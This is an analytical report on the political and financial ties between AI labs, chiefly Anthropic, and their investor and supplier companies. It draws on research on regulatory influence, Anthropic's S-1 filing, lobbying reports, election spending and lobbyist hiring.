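Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites and were no more likely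 than other organizations to cite their own work.

Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor, in which companies make general arguments and their associations do the legal work. If so, a partner company's own comment contains only part of the case the company is supporting. The "business" group covers companies of every kind, though, so the averages may not describe Amazon or Microsoft.

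A company would also be least likely to reveal what it alone knows in a public comment. A cloud company that has tested a lab's model, for example, can brief officials privately instead. The finding therefore weakens the claim that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators, but officials may still depend on companies for information.

Citations of comments in an agency's final document are also a poor measure of influence. Tran and colleagues point to Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may cite comments mainly to keep courts from striking down a rule.

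*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common narrative defending industry's position, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

The method makes these totals hard to interpret. The researchers drew 25 articles from a collection they had built up while discussing capture, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the choice of articles largely determined how common it seemed. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their answers, they had chosen none of the same codes for 35 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues describe their work as mapping capture, not measuring its extent or causes.

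Testimony has a similar limitation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines what 21 witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in six hearings on AI oversight, looking for shared ideas and industry framings. This kind of analysis can show that companies and senators share an argument, but the senators may have held the view before any company expressed it.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

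Partner companies are much larger than the organizations in most of these studies. Kalla and Broockman expected wealthy donors to get at least as much benefit as CREDO's members. That is plausible for a wealthy donor the office doesn't know, but less so for Amazon, because an office that would already meet its chief executive has little room to offer better access in return for a donation. Even with companies this large, though, officials probably ration their time and give more of it to people who seem important.

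The share-price results are also hard to extend to the largest technology companies. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.38% gain is $38 million, which a government contract could easily explain. For a company worth $2 trillion, the same gain would be $7.6 billion, which is implausibly large for one ordinary meeting.

There are also too few partner companies to repeat the study on them alone. If abnormal returns over 12 days typically vary by 5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to meetings, the standard error of the average across 2,401 independent meetings would be 5 ÷ √2,401, or about 0.1 points. That is small enough to detect an effect of 0.38 points. Across 20 meetings, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, too large to distinguish the same effect from chance.

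AI companies may differ from the lobbyists whom Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied, mainly because the companies' knowledge is rarer. Many people in Washington understand the tax code, so a lobbyist's connection to a senator on the Finance Committee is scarcer than expertise, but very few people have tested an unreleased AI model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Expertise may therefore gain AI companies more access than it gained lobbyists before 2008, especially after a security scare. That advantage should shrink if government agencies test models themselves or several companies can provide the same information.

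None of these studies isolates the effect of owning a stake in an AI lab. Kalla and Broockman varied what offices knew about donors, Brown and Huang compared companies by their meetings, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues followed lobbyists who lost a contact. Wei and colleagues asked about the AI industry in general. Birhane and colleagues' ownership category covers public officials who hold stakes in companies. The closest evidence is Bertrand and colleagues' finding that companies' political donations become more like those of their investors, but it concerns donations, not access.

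A stake in an AI lab may affect how a company uses its political access more than whether it has access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the largest companies in the country before they invested in AI labs, and Brown and Huang found that large companies were more likely to reach the White House. Investing in a lab could still give such a company a new reason to contact officials, or early knowledge of a model that makes officials want to talk to the company.

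## What contracts and securities filings show about the business ties

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it possible to estimate how much its partner companies stand to lose when a government acts against it. A company must file a registration statement describing its owners, large contracts and main risks before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, and the company had amended it three times by November 17. Companies can be sued over false statements in these documents, so the figures are more dependable than earlier press estimates.

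### What the partner companies own and sell

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% when trading began, according to final prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The preliminary filing had projected stakes of 14.7% and 13.7%, which were widely reported, including in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those projections assumed $74 a share. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, which diluted both stakes, and the price rose to $83, so Google's final $10 billion purchase bought fewer shares. The banks running the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced at closing, which lowers each stake by roughly another 0.15 percentage points.

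The table covers the four main partner companies' ties to Anthropic. The percentages for Microsoft and Nvidia are calculated from the listing price and count only the shares they bought at the listing.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | About $18bn | About $33bn, including $10bn at the listing | Promised up to $5bn in November 2025; bought at most about $2.5bn of shares at the listing | Promised up to $10bn in November 2025; bought $10bn of shares at the listing |
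| Further financing on offer | Up to $15bn | Up to $10bn | No figure published | No figure published |
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% | At most 0.2%, plus earlier shares | 0.9%, plus earlier shares |
| Votes and board seats | No general vote; elects no directors | No general vote; elects no directors | No general vote on the new shares | No general vote on the new shares |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0bn by April 2036 | $121.3bn by July 2033 | $44.9bn by May 2033 | None published; supplies chips, partly through cloud companies |
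| Resells Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Competing products | Nova models | Gemini models | Its own MAI models, and OpenAI's through Copilot | Nemotron models |

The purchases may include some of the money promised a year earlier, in November 2025. Google's purchase, for example, reduced the further financing it had to offer from $20 billion to $10 billion.

Amazon has a reported 14.6% stake in Anthropic and could raise it to 23.6% by converting the rest of its convertible notes into shares. The notes date from 2023 and 2024 and convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg values the extra shares at about $128 billion. Amazon's contract bars conversions that would take it above 12% of Anthropic, but Amazon can waive the limit. The 12% presumably uses a different share count, since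 Amazon's reported stake is already higher. If Amazon expects to convert the notes eventually, its financial interest in Anthropic's value is closer to 23.6%.

At the listing price, Amazon's existing shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Each 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of those Amazon-held shares alone by about $1.6 billion. Amazon's shareholders would notice a large fall because the stake affects the company's reported profits. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

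The filings also confirm that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

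A short government ban on one Claude model would therefore hurt Amazon mainly by lowering the value of its Anthropic shares and notes and reducing the fees it earns from reselling Claude. It would have less effect on Amazon's contracted computing sales.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) discusses circular financing, critics' term for arrangements in which suppliers finance their own customers. Broadcom is a clear example because it leases equipment to Anthropic, offers loans to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing. The term fits Amazon less well because Anthropic has promised Amazon about six times as much as Amazon has invested, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

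### Why these shares carry little formal control

Anthropic's share structure prevents Amazon from having a say in who runs the company, though almost any other investor with that much money in a company would expect one. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses the final prospectus to explain the several steps by which the structure does this.

The Class N stock that Amazon and Google hold carries a vote only where the law requires one. Delaware law, for example, generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on changes that would harm that class's rights. Class N generally becomes voting stock only when it is sold to an outside buyer, so Amazon can't gain votes by holding the stock longer.

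A single Class F share, owned by the founders' company, carries 50.1% of the voting power in general votes but has no claim on profits. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, so the founders can outvote everyone else combined. Even if Amazon's entire stake carried ordinary votes, Amazon would have only about 7% of the general vote (14.6% of 49.9%).

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through a separate class of stock. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

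The founders cannot elect a majority of the board by themselves either. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. Amazon and Google would not get a vote in either case.

Amazon and Google have no board seats or votes at Anthropic, so they cannot remove its directors or replace Dario Amodei as chief executive if they dislike its support for an AI safety law. In Bertrand and colleagues' study, board seats and votes strengthened investors' political influence.

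### Whether suppliers have power without votes

Supplying computing power could give a partner company another way to influence Anthropic. A cloud company that wanted Anthropic to stop supporting a bill could refuse to lease it more capacity, give its own AI projects priority when chips were scarce, or promote its own models over Claude to its customers. Contracts might forbid some of these actions, but Anthropic would still need chips while a court decided the case.

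Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies", according to passages quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The cloud companies that resell Claude can also see the prices and terms that Anthropic offers on their platforms.

Financing also gives suppliers options. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity, and Google can defer some of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. When its older loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can collect by keeping money it owes Anthropic under other contracts. But as Zinner points out, having these rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

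A threat to withhold computing power would work best if Anthropic could not replace the capacity and the supplier had little to lose. Anthropic has made the capacity easier to replace by using several suppliers and four kinds of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It has also built software that assigns each computing job to a suitable chip and cloud. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it is leasing computing equipment in dedicated data centers to depend less on its competitors, but it will still rely on outside companies for chips, buildings and power.

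Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October 2026, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November, so withholding $15 billion would not be much of a threat to it.

The suppliers could lose money too. If Amazon cut off Anthropic and Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion in value, and Amazon would also lose money on its notes and resale fees. Anthropic may also be relying less on the cloud companies for sales. Their marketplaces provided 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, but 44% over the first nine months. Given Anthropic's reported revenue, this implies a share of about 40% in the third quarter, though one quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

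Having several suppliers helps much less when none has spare capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term agreements, about half of its $9.9 billion computing and infrastructure expense. This capacity cost "significantly more" than capacity under long-term contracts, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The short-term capacity was a main cause of the quarter's $567 million operating loss (also covered in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company with spare long-term capacity would have little reason to buy so much at a higher price.

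A sudden shortage of computing power could also drive customers away. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed computing bills with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. If one supplier stopped serving Anthropic, the company might have to limit use of its models for months while it looked for a replacement, while still owing its other suppliers their minimum payments.

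SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, may have the most short-term leverage over Anthropic, although it is not named among the companies that bought shares at the listing. It became a competitor to Anthropic in February 2026, when it merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Between May and October, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX through 2029. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month.

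Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their two agreements with 90 days' notice after the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. SpaceX could withdraw all the capacity they cover by the end of May 2027. Much of the possible replacement capacity will arrive later. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments, $213.8 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building, or can be cancelled. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that amount after September 2027.

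SpaceX would also lose revenue by leaving the arrangement. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is "Customer B", the unnamed customer in SpaceX's accounts that provided 34.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue. A supplier rarely gives up a third of its revenue over a policy disagreement, but Musk also competes with Anthropic and may need the chips for Grok.

Anthropic's use of several suppliers weakens the claim that any one investor can dictate its policy positions, particularly over several years. The claim is more plausible over a few months, when replacement capacity may not exist. Having several suppliers also offers little protection if they all make the same demand, which could happen if the government pressured Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which sell to federal agencies.

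### The same companies' ties to OpenAI

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and its closest competitor, OpenAI, so their interests depend on both labs. Microsoft's tie to OpenAI is the oldest and largest. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% of it, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Later investments by other companies will have diluted the 27%.

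The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors, so Microsoft does not control the board. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat in July 2024. But OpenAI has depended more on Microsoft as a supplier than Anthropic appears to depend on any single cloud company. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, the direct cost of providing its products, went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors discuss. The journalist Ed Zitron made the accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them.

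In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions. At that round's valuation, the full $50 billion would buy about 6% of OpenAI. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier agreement to buy computing power from Amazon. Google became one of OpenAI's cloud suppliers in 2025 but has not announced a stake.

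If Amazon pays the full amount, it will have invested more cash in OpenAI than in Anthropic. But its Anthropic stake is worth several times as much as its OpenAI stake, because it bought most of its Anthropic shares when that company was far smaller. If a rule moved customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would therefore lose more on its Anthropic shares than it gained on its OpenAI shares, unless OpenAI's value rose by a much larger percentage than Anthropic's fell.

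The same rule would probably benefit Microsoft, whose stake in OpenAI is much larger than its stake in Anthropic. It would harm Google as an Anthropic shareholder, although some of the customers might choose Gemini. Nvidia has the least reason to take sides because it has invested heavily in both labs and sells chips to their suppliers. If shareholdings shape political positions, Microsoft should be noticeably less protective of Anthropic than Amazon and Google are.

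### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, began studying these partnerships in January 2024. Its then chair, Lina Khan, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the FTC staff's January 2025 report on the findings, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

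The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity in the labs or a share of their revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff identified three possible harms. Other AI developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, the labs might find it costly to change suppliers, and the cloud companies might obtain sensitive technical and business information unavailable to their competitors. The report did not conclude that any partnership broke the law.

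Anthropic's filings strengthen the concern about sensitive information, because the company now tells investors that its partners can see its prices on their platforms and may learn about its operations. The spending commitments are also much larger now. The three partnerships in the FTC's study involved more than $20 billion of investment in total, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon alone now come to $110 billion.

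The concern about changing suppliers is harder to assess. Anthropic cannot easily cancel its contracts, but it can run its models on several kinds of chips and has added suppliers every year. Exclusivity seems less of a problem than it was, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft now all sell both Claude and GPT models. Khan still objects to the investments, and told Axios in November 2026 that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, as Lichtenberg reported.

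British regulators considered only whether the partnerships counted as mergers they could investigate. The Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified. Amazon's did not meet the legal thresholds for the companies' British sales or market share, and the authority did not believe that Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but not control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power, so it regarded such dependence as a possible source of influence. Its decision about Google predates most of the commitments in Anthropic's S-1, so it is weak evidence about the companies' relationship today.

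The FTC has since turned to the labs' own conduct. On October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic's S-1 became public, the commission demanded that Anthropic executives testify in an AI safety investigation (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation is a risk to Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, while the earlier study of partnerships was a risk to their contracts with the lab.

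### What Anthropic told investors about politics

Anthropic presents its position on AI safety as a financial risk. Besides the possible "political backlash" that Stanciuc reported, it warned that the government's attitude towards it could damage its relationships with customers and partners (The News International, *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO*, 2026). A partner that sells to the government might, for example, promote Claude less to avoid displeasing officials. The risk factors also cover Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei's reputation and the possibility that its technology poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

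These warnings are weak evidence that any particular harm will happen. Companies list many risks in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim they weren't warned. The document is also not a neutral account of Anthropic's policy views. Mowshowitz argues that the company played down both the danger of advanced AI and its own willingness to accept costs for safety, in order to look as much like a normal business as possible.

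The warning about partners still matters because it describes a way for political pressure on Anthropic to reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft even when no law applies to them. The warning also gives those companies a reason to ask Anthropic to be less outspoken. They could ask in a phone call or at a meeting about chip deliveries, and neither side would normally have to disclose the request. Companies must tell investors about important contracts and risks, but a request to soften an executive's testimony to Congress would rarely count as either.

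Lawsuits occasionally expose private discussions of this kind. Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, revealed internal Microsoft emails about its investment in the lab. Without such evidence, if Anthropic dropped a policy position, an outsider could not tell whether an investor had asked it to, its executives had guessed what the investor wanted, or they had changed their minds.

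## What lobbying reports and political spending show

Companies must report their paid lobbying of the federal government every quarter, but they don't have to disclose what they ask of a lab in private. The reports are the only regular record that covers the labs, their partner companies and Meta in the same form. They are good evidence of how much a company lobbies but give little indication of what it wants.

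### What a lobbying report contains

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying from January to March 2026. It grouped the work into three broad areas (the computer industry, science and technology, and defense) but did not have to report how much it spent on each. For each area, it listed subjects and bills, seven lobbyists, and the institutions they had contacted: the House, the Senate and the White House Office.

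One of the bills was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Anthropic listed with the description "matters related to export controls and model distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Lobbying reports don't have to give a company's position on each bill or how much it spent on each, so a company trying to defeat this one could have filed the same description.

The list of institutions can also be misleading. Anthropic reported lobbying on supply-chain risk and the Pentagon's acceptable-use policy, the subjects at the center of its dispute with the Pentagon, but it listed no contact with the Defense Department. The two sides may still have talked often, through executives and lawyers who are not registered lobbyists. In the next quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists also met officials at the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying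 spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Commerce restricted Anthropic's models that same quarter.

On disclosure forms, a lobbying firm or company must name any other organization that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and also helps to direct it. Anthropic named none in its report. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), filed when that outside firm took Anthropic on as a client, lists none either. These filings therefore give no sign that Amazon or Google paid for and helped to direct Anthropic's lobbying. Either company could still lobby separately for the same result, and neither filing would show it.

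### How much the companies spend

The table gives the companies' own totals in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures for the four largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Most of the 2026 figures come from Axios and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | 2025 total | Average quarter in 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
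| Meta | 26.29 | 6.57 | about 7.0 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.47 | 4.38 | – |
| Google | 13.10 | 3.28 | about 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.34 | about 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.97 | 1.24 | – | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | just under 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.20 |

The approximate figures for Google and Microsoft come from subtracting second-quarter spending from the rounded half-year totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The approximate figure for Meta is calculated from Stan's statement that Meta's spending fell 15% between the two quarters.

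Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, the latest quarter, again the most of any big technology company. Estimates of combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia conflict. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put it at about $7.5 million, up 23% on the previous quarter and 61% on the year before. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) put it at nearly $6 million.

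POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the totals in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include payments to outside firms in its total, so adding those firms' reports would count some money twice. Nvidia's totals also vary between sources. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) could not trace $3.7 million of CBS News's $10.5 million figure to the filings.

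These disagreements do not affect the main pattern that the labs are spending much more while most of their partner companies are not. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly twice as much. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Amazon spent between $4.35 million and $4.59 million in each quarter from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its filings and Quiver Quantitative's (2026) summaries of them.

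Nvidia is the exception, as its lobbying budget grew nearly eightfold in 2025, according to Issue One's count in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Nvidia promised money to Anthropic only that November, and it had its own obvious reason to lobby because export controls were restricting its sales to China.

Even after this growth, the labs' lobbying operations are much smaller than those of the largest technology companies. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at six companies in the first quarter of 2026, including 88 at Alphabet and 86 at Meta. Anthropic's own report listed seven.

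### How much of the lobbying concerns AI

Almost everything in Anthropic's report concerns AI. The few exceptions include a package of bills on children's online safety and the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, is very different. Amazon spent $4.59 million, and the subjects it listed include postal rates, drones, counterfeit goods, visas and credit card fees. Of the first fourteen issue areas in the report, three mention AI by name. One of them, consumer protection, has an entry on "artificial intelligence safety and research and development". The only bill listed there is the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing power but would not set safety rules for developers. Amazon used the same words in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of that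 year, so they may be little more than boilerplate.

No one can reliably calculate AI's share of Amazon's lobbying spending from these entries. If Amazon had spent the same amount on every issue area, and the later areas mentioned AI about as often as the first fourteen, the areas that mention AI would account for about $1 million. But those areas also cover privacy, fraud, product safety and government purchasing, so the amount spent on AI lobbying could be far lower. It could also be higher, since Amazon may have discussed AI under export controls or defense without using the term. An analyst who counted every dollar in any report that mentions AI would arrive at the full $4.59 million. AI probably makes up a small share of Amazon's lobbying, but any figure for that share depends on how the analyst chooses to count.

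A count by Bloomberg Government is consistent with this. It found almost $130 million in AI-related lobbying in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Amazon was not among the top three, although it spent nearly twice as much on lobbying overall as Microsoft did. However, the count shows an association of songwriters and music publishers paying lobbyists more than Anthropic did, which is hard to reconcile with the $3.1 million that Anthropic reported for the year, nearly all of it presumably on AI. Bloomberg Government may have left out much of what companies spend on their own staff.

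*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million in AI-related lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, with over 100 organizations hiring lobbyists for the first time. Some of this growth may be relabeling, because a company that once wrote "cloud computing" on its lobbying form can now write "AI" for much the same work.

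Meta's total, the highest in the table, is a poor measure of how much the company cares about AI safety rules. Axios reported that its lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy in the second quarter, as well as on AI transparency.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry's election donations were far larger than the two labs' own lobbying budgets, and the donors' aims were clearer. The two labs and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to AI super PACs and nonprofit groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The individuals include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The donors funded opposing sides, although Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such spending, presents them as one industry buying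 influence.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, is the main group opposing state regulation of AI. Its best-known backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. It wants a single national framework and campaigns against politicians who promote state rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes this strategy as punishing them. Anthropic has given a reported $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's gift shows that this is an exaggeration, although its side had less to spend.

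Meta built its own committees instead of joining Leading the Future. They include the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and a separate one for California. Its focus on state races makes sense because states have passed most of the AI laws it dislikes.

The best-known contest was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future made him its first target, and groups linked to Public First Action spent money to help him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. His defeat may discourage other legislators from sponsoring such laws, but it is weak evidence that the money decided the race, because several well-known candidates were competing for the same voters and the attacks also brought Bores attention that a state legislator rarely gets.

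Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are not among the major donors that Campaign Legal Center singles out in its $180 million count, but they might have given to nonprofit groups that keep their donors secret. Google spent heavily in California. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report that technology interests put tens of millions of dollars into California state races that could decide the future of AI regulation and data centers there, and they describe Google and Meta as fighting AI regulation.

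Google's political spending is one of the few records here that show which side a partner company took. Google owned about a seventh of Anthropic, which was paying to elect supporters of AI safeguards, yet its spending resembled that of Meta, which owned no stake in Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because Google also cares about data centers, privacy law and its own Gemini models, and because Anthropic's money went mainly to federal races. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a large stake alone leads a company to support its lab's political positions.

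Smaller donations may eventually provide a better test. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), Anthropic set up AnthroPAC in April 2026 to give to candidates of both parties, using voluntary employee donations of up to $5,000 a year each. It would take 8,000 employees giving the maximum to match the company's reported gift to Public First Action. But Bertrand and colleagues studied this kind of committee when they found that companies' donations become more similar to those of their investors. Researchers could check whether AnthroPAC's candidates overlap more with those of Amazon's and Google's committees than with those of Meta's.

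### Trade associations

A company can oppose a bill through a trade association instead of in its own name. The association files its own lobbying report, and it writes to legislators and may go to court under its own name. Its members share both the cost and the blame. Sharing the blame matters to a company that has publicly promised to support "responsible" regulation or that does not want to criticize a lab it partly owns.

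Technology companies that invest in an AI lab can also fund groups that lobby against the lab's positions. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a bill on safety disclosures by large AI developers that became law that year. Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded partly by Amazon and Google, lobbied against the bill, even though both companies owned shares in Anthropic.

That does not prove that Amazon or Google wanted the bill to fail. An association has many members and rarely publishes how it reached a position. A member may have argued against the position and lost, or paid no attention because it joined for help with a different issue. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make general arguments while associations do the legal work. If so, the most detailed objections to a bill may come from the groups whose members are hardest to hold responsible.

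Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) counts trade associations together with 11 technology companies. This gives a fuller picture of the industry's effort, but an association's spending cannot be attributed to any one member. Amazon's *2025 Political Engagement Statement* (2025) covers lobbying and campaign contributions, and lists AI as one of ten policy subjects the company lobbies on, along with transportation, space policy and healthcare. Such statements are useful, but companies decide how much to include.

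### Hiring former officials

Anthropic has hired people with connections in both parties. Its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 lists three new lobbyists. One worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, for more than a decade and then became President Biden's liaison to the Senate. Another worked in Biden's Defense Department, then for a Democratic member of the House until January 2026, and was lobbying for Anthropic before the end of March. The third worked for the House Financial Services Committee.

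Fierce Government Relations gave Anthropic access to Republicans. All six lobbyists on the firm's registration, which took effect in November 2025, had worked for Republican politicians or administrations. One had been a special assistant to President Trump in his first term, and another was policy director for Representative Elise Stefanik. While Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, these contacts were probably more valuable than the Democratic ones. The November 2026 elections will have changed that because, as Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found, a connection loses much of its value when the official loses power.

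Lobbying reports understate how many lobbyists are former officials. Anthropic's report lists no past government jobs for four of its seven lobbyists, but Legis1 found that at least two of the four had worked for members or committees of the House. Companies normally disclose these jobs only when they first list a lobbyist. Amazon's latest report lists none for its long-serving lobbyists, so comparing it with Anthropic's would wrongly suggest that Anthropic relies more on former officials.

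Demand for such people is strong across the industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes lobbyists who worked on technology policy in government and now lobby on AI. At one of their firms, AI accounts for more than 30% of federal lobbying revenue. If a lab and its partner company hired the same firm, that would be a sign of the shared lobbying that Jiao found between companies and their institutional investors. Researchers can already check for this because outside firms must register each client.

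### How the European Union's register compares

The European Union runs a single Transparency Register for its Parliament, Council and Commission. Lobbyists must join it before meeting commissioners or senior Commission officials. Each organization reports its estimated yearly lobbying costs, the number of people involved, the laws it is trying to influence and the associations it belongs to.

| | United States | European Union |
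|---|---|---|
| Spending | Quarterly, to the nearest $10,000 | Yearly, usually as a range |
| Meetings | Institutions only, with no dates or names | Date, subject and participants for commissioners and senior officials |
| Trade associations | A company need not list the ones it has joined | Companies list their memberships |
| Lobbyists' past government jobs | Required for new lobbyists | Not required |
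| Side taken on a law | Not required | Not required |

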